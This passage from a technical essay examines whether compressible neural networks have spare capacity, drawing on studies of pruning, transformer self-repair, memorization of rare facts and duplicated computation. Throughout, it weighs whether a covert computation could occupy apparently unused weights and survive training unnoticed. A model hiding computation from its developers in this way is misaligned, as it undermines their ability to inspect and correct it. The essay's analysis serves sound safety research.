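Song and colleagues explain the result by comparing the loss to a long valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. They give an example with two weights:

L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²)

The valley is steep along x and nearly flat along y. At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the slope is 10 along x and 0.5 along y, so more than 99% of the gradient's length lies along x. But reducing x to zero lowers the loss by only 0.05, while reducing y to zero lowers it by 0.125. With a step size of 0.0001, x halves in about seven steps and y in about 7,000.

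Random batches keep pushing x off the valley floor. In the example, each step at this point adds a random push of 0.005 to x, in either direction. The gradient then points mostly back toward the floor, but correcting x makes little lasting progress. That progress comes from the slow movement along y. When Song and colleagues switched their digit-reading network from random batches to the full dataset, the gradient's alignment with the steep directions disappeared almost at once.

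Their experiments used small datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 training examples, but later studies found similar results. In *BSFA* (2025), the speed of training hardly depended on the size of steps in the steep directions but depended markedly on their size in the other directions. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports that networks trained from the start without steps in the steep directions often match ordinary SGD, though training often becomes unstable when steps are large. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) extends the result to training in which several machines train separately and periodically average their weights.

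The two-weight example also shows why compression can mislead us about how much a flat direction mattered during training. At the minimum, an error of 0.1 in x raises the loss by 5, but the same error in y raises it by only 0.005, so an engineer could store y very coarsely. Yet if training began at x = 1 and y = 1, reducing y lowered the loss by 0.5 and took most of the training time. The final curvature measures how precisely a weight must keep its value, not how much training gained by moving it there.

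These results don't show that every flat direction helps. Song and colleagues separated a few steep directions from all the others, and the loss may never change along some of those others. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) instead groups directions by how a small change in the starting weights affects the final weights. In one large group, the change passes through training almost unaltered. Training confined to that group made no progress unless the researchers allowed it thousands of directions, while training confined to the remaining directions worked about as well as usual. This makes the large group a better candidate for unused space than the flat directions as a whole.

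### Narrow skills that need broad training

Sometimes a network has the capacity for a skill but can learn it only by learning something else first. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) built a puzzle to show this in *On the creation of narrow AI*. Each input had 64 bits plus four switches, and each switch had its own set of four bits. With one switch on, the right answer was the parity of that switch's four bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are ones and 0 otherwise. With all four switches on, it was the parity of all 16 bits in the four sets.

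The researchers trained 40 networks on a mixture of the four short problems and the long one, and 27 learned the long problem, usually within 200 million examples. They trained another 40 on the long problem alone, and none had learned it after two billion examples. Both groups had the same architecture, so the second group could have represented the solution.

Learning the short problems first probably makes the long one easier. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four bits from 64, but nearly 500 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that has already found the four short parities only has to combine them to solve the long problem. Networks with two hidden layers, which can find the short answers in one layer and combine them in the next, learned faster and more reliably than networks with one. But 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer succeeded on the mixture, so this is probably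 not the whole explanation.

Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived, and point out that developers can train self-driving cars without first training them on a broad collection of text. But if a large model does learn some skills this way, a compression test on only one of them will be misleading. The test will make the parts of the network used for other tasks look redundant, even though the network may never have learned the tested skill without those tasks.

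### The scaffolding objection

All of this is compatible with the idea that the network needs the extra structure only during training. If so, the losing tickets and intermediate structures may leave capacity free for new computation once training ends.

For that to be true, the finished network must no longer use the structure for anything. The shared-job and learned-zero networks show that successful pruning doesn't establish this. Michaud and colleagues found the old structure hard to separate even in their small puzzle. They trained networks on two families of parity problems, then removed neurons to keep one skill and lose the other. Even after they had pruned as far as they could without permanently losing the first skill, a little retraining often restored part of the second. Clearing the space in this case took extra training that penalized whole groups of weights, which separated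 the two skills much better.

For a new computation to use the spare capacity, the weights must also change after the original training ends, which won't happen if the developer freezes them. If a second phase of training follows, as when a company trains a language model on text and then on assigned tasks, the redundancy that helped the first phase may become available. But the second phase may need that redundancy for its own learning.

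The results on timing give the objection some support. In some networks, pruning about halfway through training did no lasting harm, so many weights were perhaps no longer needed by then. But Frankle and colleagues repeated the full training schedule after each pruning, so the pruned network got about one and a half schedules of training. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the second half alone would have been enough.

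Even if the network can spare some weights after training, it needed them while it was learning. If a covert computation had occupied 80% of the weights from the start and learning could not use them, the rest would have been in much the same position as the small random networks that learned slowly and ended up less accurate. Training would have taken longer or ended with a higher loss.

Gradient descent doesn't respond to that future disadvantage, however, because each step depends only on the effects of small changes to the current weights. It might overwrite the computation if the same weights could immediately do something useful, but not just because they might be useful 10,000 steps later. Training may therefore keep the computation even when that is worse for the developer.

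Some networks seem larger than they need to be, even for learning. VGG-16 and ResNet-18 kept full accuracy after Frankle and colleagues deleted a random 20% of their weights before training. This is better evidence of spare capacity than pruning a trained network, because these networks had to learn with only the remaining weights. But it doesn't mean that 20% of the weights in the full network are unused. Both are image classifiers trained on fairly small datasets, and a language model trained on trillions of words may have less spare capacity.

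### Averaging out noise

A second unit that does the same job as the first can make the result more reliable. Suppose that two units each receive a signal x with some noise, and the network averages them:

u₁ = x + n₁, u₂ = x + n₂

output = ½u₁ + ½u₂ = x + ½(n₁ + n₂)

Each unit supplies half of the output signal. If the two noises are independent, with an average of zero and a variance of s², the noise in the output has variance

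¼(s² + s²) = ½s²

Deleting the second unit and doubling the weight on the first changes the output to x + n₁, whose noise has variance s², twice as much as before. If s² is 0.04, the mean squared error rises from 0.02 to 0.04. On test data without noise, both networks output exactly x, so the deletion doesn't increase the test error.

If the training data contained this noise, premise 2 is false here, because training did reward the second unit. Using that unit for another task would raise the training loss by ½s², although a test without noise would show no increase. If the training data had no such noise, the protection is a side effect that training did not reward.

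Noise also changes which directions are flat. In the shared-job network f(x) = (a + b)x, raising a and lowering b by the same amount doesn't change the output. If a and b instead weight two noisy copies of x, the noise adds s²(a² + b²) to the mean squared error, and the curvature in that direction rises from 0 to 2s². For a fixed a + b, the added error is smallest when a = b.

The benefit of each additional unit shrinks quickly. With N independent copies, the noise has variance s²/N, so removing one of two units adds 0.5s² to the variance, while removing one of ten adds only about 0.011s². Eventually another copy reduces the noise so little that training pressure may be too weak to preserve it. Copies with identical noise give no protection, and the space they use may be wasted.

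### Dropout

Developers sometimes make networks redundant on purpose, for example by using dropout, which switches off a random fraction of the units at each training step. The usual version also scales up the outputs of the remaining units to keep the average the same. After training, all the units stay on.

Dropout favors sharing work between units, as in the earlier shared-job network. The input and target are both 1, and dropout switches each unit off half the time and doubles the output of any unit that stays on. If each unit normally produces half of the output, the total is 0 a quarter of the time, 1 half the time and 2 a quarter of the time, so the mean squared error is 0.5. If one unit produces all of the output, the total is 0 or 2, and the error is 1. With dropout off, both versions are exactly right, so an ordinary test would not show the benefit of sharing.

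A network trained to work with missing units may also be easier to prune. Frankle and Carbin trained three image classifiers with half the units turned off at each step, which raised test accuracy by 2.1 to 3.0 percentage points before any pruning. Iterative pruning then raised accuracy further, by a maximum of 2.3 to 4.7 points depending on the classifier. Such a network can be highly compressible because its training directly rewarded a kind of redundancy.

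### Self-repair in language models

Language models trained without dropout also compensate for damage. Transformers, the usual design for these models, contain attention heads and MLP layers. The MLP layers process each position in the text separately. Both components add their results to a running total that determines a score, or logit, for every possible next word. To test for compensation, researchers measure how much one component directly adds to the right word's score, then replace its output with what it produced on unrelated text and measure how much the score actually falls.

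In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled whole attention layers, one at a time, in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that each left a fact unfinished, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. When they disabled one attention layer, a later one often contributed more, and some late MLP layers that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less. When the disabled layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

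Results for single heads are less consistent. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) describes experiments that disabled heads one at a time in several models, using ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right word's score and disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the network have made up the other 0.3. On average, Rushing and Nanda found partial repair in many later layers, but the amount varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the score rose when they disabled a head that had been helping.

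Part of the compensation for a disabled head comes from arithmetic. Before the model computes its scores, it divides the running total by a measure of the total's size. Disabling a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division leaves the other contributions larger. By a rough estimate, this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. This part of the compensation involves no backup component whose space could be reused.

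Researchers have also found neurons that normally cancel part of an attention head's contribution. Suppose that a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. Disabling the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the score falls by only 0.3 even though no neuron has become active to compensate.

Two studies from 2026 look at what the compensating parts do before the damage. Both use GPT-2 small, an early language model, and sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Three heads do most of the copying of the right name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three, and the right name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads, identified in earlier research, raised their direct contribution from 0.57 to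 1.68. When Gong and colleagues held the backups at their original outputs, the lead fell by another 0.57.

Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Pruning methods that measure each part's importance separately and add up the results would underestimate this damage. Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly inactive backup can be indistinguishable from a useless part under any measure that examines one component at a time in the intact network, so a low importance score could indicate either.

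They call the backups dormant, but a contribution of 0.57 is already about a third of what these heads provide after the damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such parts are at work all along. They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each, they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the effect on the verdict, and weakened or reversed the signal from these neurons in measured steps. For most of the later units they tested, the contribution to the right answer followed a straight line:

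E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is fully reversed. The "own" term is the part of the unit's contribution that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ measures how the rest varies with the signal. A unit with an own contribution of 1 and a γ of −3 contributes −2 in the intact model, 1 when the signal is gone and 4 when it is reversed. The unit follows the same rule in all three cases, even though its increasing contribution looks like compensation for the lost signal.

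Of 81 units, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those worked against it. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the rule, and all seven worked against the signal. This fits Gong and colleagues' finding that the backups' response grows gradually as more of the main heads are removed.

Both studies have limits. Ahmad and colleagues picked units that visibly promote or suppress words related to truth, so their proportions may not hold for other units, and their main task required only a single true-or-false answer. Gong and colleagues' method for selecting heads did better than random selection in all eight other models they tested, but its rankings had an average correlation of only 0.12 with direct measurements of repair on four mechanisms. Gradual compensation has good support in a few well-studied cases, but nobody has measured how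 much of a large model's capacity provides it.

### Whether a backup could do other work

McGrath and colleagues note that this kind of damage never occurs in normal use, so protection against it "appears to be a waste of parameters". They conjecture that training might occasionally break parts of the network, which would make backups useful, as dropout does. If backups don't help during training, their weights might be available for something else.

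Rushing and Nanda's results suggest that at least some backup heads also serve another purpose. On more general text, they saw the so-called backup heads in GPT-2 small copying names themselves. Less copying remains for the backups once the main heads have done it, and when the main heads are missing, the backups may simply be responding to the same cue as usual. If so, the protection is a side effect of the useful work these heads do on other text, and reassigning them would harm that work.

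The backups may still do less than other heads. Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads and the eight backups, and the model's predictions on unrelated text shifted by a KL divergence of 0.09. When they removed eight random heads instead of the backups, the shift was 0.24. The backups mattered less on this text than the average head, but an average over unrelated text could miss a function that matters only occasionally.

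A second computation would also be limited by how these parts produce their output. A neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its current activation and adds the result to the running total. If it usually makes the word "true" more likely, using it for anything else will also make "true" more likely, unless another unit cancels the effect or later layers ignore it. A neuron that is inactive on most inputs could still carry a message on them, but only by changing the total. And if Ahmad and colleagues are right, many apparent backups are never inactive, so a second computation would have to share them with the first.

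None of these experiments tried to train a backup component on a second task. A direct test for usable slack would train only the eight backup heads in GPT-2 small on a new task and check whether the loss rises on ordinary text, including text where they normally copy names. Removing the three main heads afterward would show whether the backup heads could still compensate for their loss.

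## Capacity held for rare inputs

A network may also keep weights that it needs only for rare inputs. A language model needs the name of a small company's chief executive for a tiny share of the text it processes, but no other name is correct there. When importance is averaged over ordinary text, the weights behind such a fact appear to contribute almost nothing.

Take the two-weight network again,

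f(x₁, x₂) = a·x₁ + b·x₂

and suppose that x₂ equals 1 on one input in a thousand and 0 on the rest. The target is x₁ + x₂, so the correct value of both weights is 1. Deleting b leaves 999 outputs in a thousand unchanged and makes the other one wrong by 1. The average squared error rises by

(1/1000) × 1² = 0.001

With a tolerance of 0.01, b counts as spare. Optimal Brain Damage gives the same figure, 0.001, which is half the curvature for b (0.002) times the square of its value (1).

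In the silent-input network, where x₂ was always zero in training, deleting b did no harm. A small test may not reveal the difference between these two networks. In a random sample of 500 inputs, there is a 61% chance that x₂ is never 1. In that case b appears unused, and even overwriting it with random values would do no visible harm.

Small increases in error also add up. Suppose that a network has 1,000 weights like b and that each input needs exactly one of them. Deleting any one of these weights would raise the error by only 0.001, but deleting them all would raise it by 1.

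### Images on which pruned networks disagree

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) examined how pruning changes image classifiers' predictions on individual images, not just their average accuracy. For each level of pruning, they trained 30 networks while gradually deleting the smallest weights. They also trained 30 networks without pruning. They then identified the test images for which the label most pruned networks predicted differed from the label most unpruned networks predicted.

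On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 72.6%. In 637 classes, the change in accuracy differed significantly from the overall change. The groups of pruned and unpruned networks disagreed on about 10% of the test images.

The researchers then showed 1,230 images to 85 people, who did not know which ones the networks had disagreed on. About 44% of the disputed images required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. Of the disputed images, 59% contained several objects, compared with 40% of the others, and 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9%. Even the unpruned networks classified only about 40% of the disputed images correctly.

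Pruning also made the networks more sensitive to corrupted images. Networks with 90% of their weights removed were 40% less accurate than unpruned networks on images with one kind of random noise, but only 8% less accurate on images with altered brightness.

Hooker and colleagues conclude that unpruned networks use most of their capacity for atypical examples, which goes further than their evidence. Storing the weights in 16 bits instead of 32 barely changed accuracy, yet it produced 2,019 disputed images, compared with 5,136 at 90% pruning. Many disputed images were therefore probably near ties, where any small difference could change the result. The pruning also took place during training, so the experiment compares networks that learned with different numbers of weights and doesn't show what the deleted weights would have done in a finished network. It did establish that a small change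 in average accuracy can hide a large change on particular inputs.

### Why long-tailed data can require memorization

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a theoretical reason for a network to hold capacity for rare cases. Real data contain many small groups, such as photographs of one bird species from one angle. A few groups are common and many are rare, so the distribution has a long tail.

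Suppose only one of the n examples in a training set comes from a particular group. The group might make up about 1/n of all data, in which case remembering the example's label will help with future examples. Or it might be so rare that the label will never be useful again. One example isn't enough to tell which is true, so a learning method has to memorize the label in either case to get close to the lowest possible error.

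Feldman counts an example as memorized if the network is much more likely to get it right after training with it than after training on the same data without it. The main theorem then puts a price on failing to fit the examples that are the only ones from their group:

extra error ≥ τ₁ × (expected number of such examples the network gets wrong)

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen group, and τ₁ is the average frequency of a group that appeared exactly once. One of Feldman's examples has 50,000 groups and 50,000 training examples, and the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i. This makes τ₁ about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the training examples are alone in their group. With ten possible labels, a network that guessed on those examples would get nine-tenths of them wrong. The extra error would be about 0.9 × 0.17 × 0.47,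 or 7 percentage points, on top of an unavoidable error of 15 points.

Feldman treats compression as one way of limiting memorization, and shows that this limit raises error more when data are scarce. For a ten-label problem with 5,000 groups, halving the ability to memorize raises error by 1.5 percentage points with 50,000 training examples and by 3.5 points with 10,000. If one network learned both populations, the same limit would raise error more than twice as much for the population with fewer examples.

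Feldman's theory assumes that the network can't infer a rare group's label from the rest of the data. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), cautions that it is unclear how far such results extend to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare cases can be more useful than the theory implies, because a network can combine them to handle new cases.

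Premise 2 of the compressibility argument is that the removed part of the network did nothing that training rewards. This is false if the removed part stored a training label, even one that later turns out to be useless, because fitting the label lowered the training loss, which is what training rewards.

### Rare facts in flat directions

Averaging affects curvature the same way it affects loss. In the one-in-a-thousand network, the curvature for b is 2 on the inputs that use it and 0 on all others, so the average is 0.002. The loss can therefore curve sharply along a direction for a few inputs and look almost flat over the whole dataset.

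Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found this pattern in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They estimated the average curvature of several weight matrices, split each matrix into components ordered from steep to flat, and removed the flattest components in three layers. They compared the edited model's scores with the original model's.

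| Task | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

On the factual questions, accuracy changed little for common types, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for the rarest type, the chief executive of a company. The rarity ranking is approximate because it came from an earlier model with different training data. The edit also made predictions worse on average, raising perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word-piece, from 19.0 to 22.8.

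Many of these directions held facts and memorized text that few inputs require. Someone who looked only at average curvature, or only at the reasoning scores, might have mistaken the directions for unused space.

### What quantization removes from language models

In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) rotated the activations of four language models, a common step that spreads out extreme values, and then rounded them to four bits. The models had roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. They measured the models' perplexity and their accuracy on closed-book questions, which a model must answer from its weights alone.

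With the best settings, perplexity rose by 6–16% and closed-book accuracy fell by 10–23%, both in relative terms. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, went from 56.2% to 50.3% on one set of trivia questions while its perplexity rose from 7.81 to 8.36. After rounding, each model missed 139 to 164 questions it had previously answered correctly and correctly answered only 44 to 58 it had previously missed, so the rounding did more than make the answers noisier.

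Sathyanarayanan and Xu estimated how obscure each fact was by counting how many of the other three models could supply it before quantization. The models lost 43–51% of the facts that no other model could supply, but generally only 6–9% of those that all three others could, a six- to eightfold difference. The difference was smaller in Qwen3-1.7B (43% against 19%), though that model had only 18 facts that no other model could supply.

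Initial uncertainty alone does not explain why the models lost more of the obscure facts. Among answers with similar initial confidence, they lost 38–56% of the facts that no other model supplied and 9–12% of those that all three others supplied. The number of other models that supplied a fact is only a proxy for how often it appeared in training, which the study did not measure.

To test whether the losses were peculiar to rounding, the researchers replaced the rounding error with random Gaussian noise of the same average power, using a harsher setting than before. Of the 777 questions Llama-3.2-3B had answered correctly, it missed 227 with rounding and 506 with the noise. The noise also affected obscure facts most. Yet perplexity was almost the same, at 8.84 with rounding and 8.94 with noise. The gap in missed questions was much smaller for Qwen3-1.7B, which missed 211 with rounding and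 247 with noise.

A second control kept the size of every rounding error and randomized only its sign. Llama-3.2-3B lost 242 questions, about as many as with real rounding, so the extra harm from Gaussian noise came from how it spread the error across the activations. Many kinds of disturbance seem to damage mainly the recall of obscure facts, and perplexity can fail to reflect a twofold difference in that damage.

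These results show that obscure facts have little margin for error, but not where the model stores them, because rounding activations removes no weights. The conclusions still held when Sathyanarayanan and Xu also rounded the weights to four bits.

### Words that a model can use but not define

In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) tested 27 downloadable models, from 0.35 to 14 billion parameters, at several levels of compression down to about 2.6 bits per weight. They asked each model to write three sentences containing each of 429 rare English words and, separately, to define each word.

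At the lowest precision, three models lost more than 97% of their original score on both tests. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B, produced strings of digits and fragments of mixed scripts, and its perplexity rose from 9 to 21,797. A global collapse like this provides no evidence about capacity for rare inputs in particular, because everything else failed too.

The losses were more selective in the models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. These models all gave 20–67% fewer correct definitions, but most still used the words in sentences nearly as often as before. Granite-4.0-H-1B used the supplied words only 2% less often but gave 44% fewer correct definitions. It wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe" and, when asked to define "dirge", answered that it was not a recognized English word.

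Including a word from the prompt is easier than defining it, so the gap between the tests could reflect difficulty alone. To check this, Singh and colleagues also asked for definitions of 100 common words. Granite-4.0-H-1B lost 12% of the common words and 44% of the rare ones, and six of the eight small models lost significantly more of the rare words. Rarity also mattered within the rare list, where Granite-4.0-H-1B lost 57% of the words it could originally define in the rarest third and 37% in the least rare third.

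Perplexity was again a poor indicator of how much a model had lost. It rose by 48% in Granite-4.0-H-1B and by 45% in Qwen2.5-7B, which lost only 3.6% of its definitions. A 48% rise in perplexity is an increase of 0.39 in the loss, within the tolerance of 0.5 that Urdshals and colleagues used. By that standard, a model could lose over two-fifths of its rare definitions and still count as successfully compressed.

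Most models above about 3 billion parameters lost no more than 14% of their definitions. This helps the case for spare capacity, since these models kept most of this rare knowledge at a sixth of the usual 16 bits per weight. But obscure dictionary words are probably not the rarest things that a 14-billion-parameter model has learned. Size also does not always seem to help. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that compression hurts larger language models more, in work that includes quantization and attention-head pruning.

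### When rare knowledge survives better

Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, found the opposite pattern for facts. They applied 11 compression methods to three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and sorted questions by the popularity of their subjects. One model lost 19% of its correct answers about obscure subjects and 38–40% of those about better-known ones after they removed 5% of its layers. The differences were smaller under four-bit quantization, and the pattern was less consistent on a second set of questions.

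Singh and colleagues point out that popularity differs from word frequency, and that models of this size also kept most of their rare definitions. Good guesses could also explain some of the correct answers about obscure subjects. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, note that a model can often reduce its loss on a rare fact by predicting something typical, such as that a person born in 18th-century France was a peasant. Such a guess depends on common patterns, so it might survive compression better than a specific memory.

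The results also depend on the type of test and the compression method. In *UniComp* (2026), a pruned 8-billion-parameter model kept 84% of its score on multiple-choice knowledge questions but only 40% of its reasoning score. This is roughly the reverse of what Merullo and colleagues found when they removed flat directions. *ACE-Compression* (2026) finds that broad exam knowledge is fairly stable under quantization and suffers more from pruning. Multiple-choice questions are easier than unaided recall because they show the right answer among the options.

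Compression often, but not always, damages rare knowledge first. Either way, the argument that compressible networks have spare capacity has a problem, because a small rise in average loss doesn't show which abilities compression has damaged.

### Occupied space and small costs

The weight b in the one-in-a-thousand network is already in use. Changing it from 1 to some other value c adds

0.001 × (c − 1)²

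to the loss on the full training distribution. A covert computation that needed b to be 3 would cost 0.004. Premise 3, that the removed part could hold another computation at no loss, is false for this weight even though b passed the compression test.

A defender of the argument could reply, with some justification, that such a small increase in loss has no practical effect on training. Badhe and colleagues explain that the expected gradient from a rare fact is proportional to its frequency, and that updates from common data often overwrite what the network has learned from it. In the example, if x₁ has a mean square of 1 and the step size is 0.1, an error in a halves in about three steps on average, while an error in b takes about 3,500.

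But anyone who makes this reply has to drop the claim that the space is empty and rely on weak selection instead. If selection is merely weak, longer training or larger batches might be enough to remove the covert computation.

The network's rare knowledge is some evidence that small increases in average loss can influence training. Gradient descent stored this knowledge using infrequent signals. If a covert computation displaced a rare fact and training continued on similar data, the same signals would push the network to relearn it. The covert computation might still remain, because the network could relearn the fact with other weights. The signals would also disappear if a later phase of training left out the relevant data.

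The added error also grows with the space a covert computation needs. In the network with 1,000 rarely used weights, deleting ten to make room raises the error by 0.01, while deleting 500 raises it by 0.5. A small computation might displace facts that almost never matter, but a larger one would have to displace more valuable facts.

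## Duplicated and spread-out computation that occupies space

A network may also contain unnecessary structure that can't yet be reused for new computation. For example, a network might learn addition twice, using one set of neurons for sums written in digits and another for sums written in words. Unlike duplicates that average out noise, the second set adds no benefit, because one set could have handled both kinds of sum. Yet deleting or overwriting either set would leave the network unable to do one kind. Space becomes available only once the same neurons handle both.

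### Wider networks use more weights

If a task needs a fixed number of weights, a wider network should use that number and leave the rest idle. Schoots, Jackson and colleagues tested whether image classifiers instead follow something like Parkinson's law, that work expands to fill the time available, in *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models* (2024). They trained networks at 0.1 to 5 times the usual width, then repeatedly deleted the smallest 2% of the weights in each layer, without retraining, until accuracy had fallen by 5%. The share of weights left at that point is the network's effective density.

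One group of networks read handwritten digits and was fully connected, so every neuron in a layer fed every neuron in the next. At the usual width, 43.3% of the weights remained, or about 115,000. At five times that width, the effective density was 32.2%, whereas it would have been 6% if the task needed only those 115,000 weights.

| Width | Weights before pruning | Effective density if the number needed were fixed | Measured effective density | Weights left (approximate) |
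|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1x | 23,920 | 100% | 70.6% | 17,000 |
| 0.5x | 125,600 | 91.0% | 50.7% | 64,000 |
| 1x | 266,200 | 43.3% | 43.3% | 115,000 |
| 2x | 592,400 | 19.5% | 39.0% | 231,000 |
| 5x | 1,931,000 | 6.0% | 32.2% | 622,000 |

After pruning, the widest network still had more weights than the unpruned network at twice the usual width. The extra weights did not give it a lower loss, since the researchers stopped training every network in this group at the same loss. The widest network contains all the narrower networks, so it could have used any of their solutions, but training did not find them.

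Networks of other designs, trained on small color photographs, gave similar results up to twice the usual width. Among them, residual networks had an effective density between 53% and 55% at every width, so the number of weights they needed grew in proportion to their size.

Pruning without retraining measures how many weights a trained network uses, which can be far more than the task requires. One of Frankle and Carbin's winning tickets for this same architecture performed the task with fewer than 10,000 weights, while the normally trained network depends on roughly 100,000. A better pruning method might lower the 100,000 figure.

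Schoots and colleagues trained without weight decay, so nothing steadily shrank the weights that the networks did not need. Leftover starting values don't seem to explain the result in the wide fully connected networks, where most of the weights that ended up smallest had not started among the smallest. They may help explain it in some of the other networks. The wide networks may also compute slightly different functions that need more weights. Both tasks are small, so the percentages may not carry over to language models.

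The number of removable weights also grew with width, from about 151,000 at the usual width to 1.3 million at five times that width. Some of these weights may be usable for something else, though the experiment did not test whether they were learned zeros. The experiment does count against the idea that training uses only as much of a large network as the task needs and leaves the rest blank.

Spread-out solutions can also be fragile. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) describes a small network trained with SGD that reproduced a symmetrical picture of a skull exactly. Internally, the network used a patchwork of far more patterns than the picture needed and had no representation of the symmetry. Changing individual weights almost always broke the symmetry, so the picture still depended on the unnecessary patterns.

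### Learning the same text several times

Language models can waste capacity by learning the same thing repeatedly. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, demonstrated this by giving models several copies of one language. A model reads text as numbered word-pieces, or tokens. Howe and Wingate started with a vocabulary of 16,384 tokens and made c copies of it, so that token t in copy j, counting from zero, got the number

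j × 16,384 + t

If "apple" is token 500 in the first copy, it is 16,884 in the second and 33,268 in the third. Each copy made up an equal share of the training text. The copies had the same grammar, facts and statistics, but the model started with no information that they were related. Ideally, it would learn the language once, along with c names for each token.

The researchers trained models with about one million to one billion parameters on 131 billion tokens of web text. More copies slowed training and raised the final loss. A 42-million-parameter model needed five times as many steps to reach a loss of 4.5 with eight copies as with one. In a 15-million-parameter model, two copies raised the final loss by 0.154 and four raised it by 0.310, a 36% increase in perplexity. The loss leveled off at these higher values, so training on too little text in each copy does not fully explain the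 increase.

To find out what was taking up capacity, Howe and Wingate kept one copy in English and varied the other. The model learned English as efficiently as a model trained on English alone when the second copy was random tokens, but less efficiently when it was English or Russian. The drop in efficiency therefore came from learning the structure of the second copy, rather than from the extra tokens.

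They also showed in two ways that the model could handle all the copies at almost no cost:

- **Matching starting values.** They gave "apple" the same initial vector in every copy and did the same for all other tokens. The vectors were free to change during training, but the model performed as well as one trained on a single copy.
- **Copying after training.** They trained a model on one copy, duplicated its vocabulary tables, and continued training on two, four or eight copies. The loss jumped at first, then returned to the single-copy level within 2% of the original number of steps.

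Only the vocabulary tables grow with the number of copies. In the 15-million-parameter model, the other layers have 6.3 million weights however many copies there are. Those layers had enough capacity for every copy if the copies shared computation, but training from an ordinary random start did not reach that solution in a million steps.

A network can therefore behave as if it were full even though a more compact solution exists. The duplicates are in use, and a further computation would probably have to compete with them for capacity, as the Russian text did with the English. Someone who knew only that a compact solution exists could overestimate how much of the network is spare.

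Howe and Wingate saw similar competition between two ways of writing the same facts. They invented 15,000 people and described them in short biographies and in question-and-answer pairs. A model trained only on the biographies could complete 83.8% of the facts in them. Adding the questions, which contained no new facts, lowered this to 51.5% when the two formats had separate vocabularies and to 18.8% when they shared one. In both cases the model answered nearly all the questions correctly.

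The cloned vocabularies are a deliberate worst case, since real languages share some words and symbols. When Howe and Wingate trained models on English and Chinese, sharing a vocabulary helped only a little compared with keeping the vocabularies completely separate, but these runs covered only the early part of training. Most of the results come from single training runs. Howe and Wingate don't claim that duplicated structure causes similar problems elsewhere.

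### Facts that a model must store twice

Some seemingly wasteful duplication is hard to avoid. To answer "Who is Bob's mother's boss?", a model has to look up Bob's mother and then her boss. A transformer runs through its layers once for each token. If it stores the fact about the boss only in an early layer, it has already passed that layer by the time it identifies Bob's mother. It may therefore need one copy of its facts in earlier layers and another in later ones.

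Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, tested this by measuring how much models of different sizes could learn. With N people and R types of relationship, each answer takes about log₂ N bits, so the storage needed is

- N × R × log₂ N bits to store every fact once,
- 2 × N × R × log₂ N bits to store every fact twice, and
- N × R² × log₂ N bits to memorize the answer to every two-step question.

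For 1,000 people and 17 relationships, these come to about 170,000, 340,000 and 2.9 million bits. Earlier research found that transformers can memorize around 2 bits per parameter. On that assumption, the results fit storing each fact twice much better than the alternatives. When the models wrote out the intermediate answer, which lets them run through the layers again, the results fit storing each fact once.

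The models' mistakes also suggested that they stored facts twice. If training included a fact only in one-step questions, the model could not use it in a two-step question. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the models stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter in the simplest case, and a direct search of their activations did not find the intermediate answers. If the models do store facts twice, freeing the space used by the second copy by merging it with the first would also require changing how the model works.

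### Superposition and interference

Duplication uses several parts of a network for one job. Networks also do the reverse and use one part for several jobs. In superposition, several features share the same units, where a feature is anything the network represents, such as the fact that a passage is in French. Even a single unit can carry two features, x₁ and x₂, if neither is ever negative and they are never active together:

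h = x₁ − x₂

y₁ = max(0, h), y₂ = max(0, −h)

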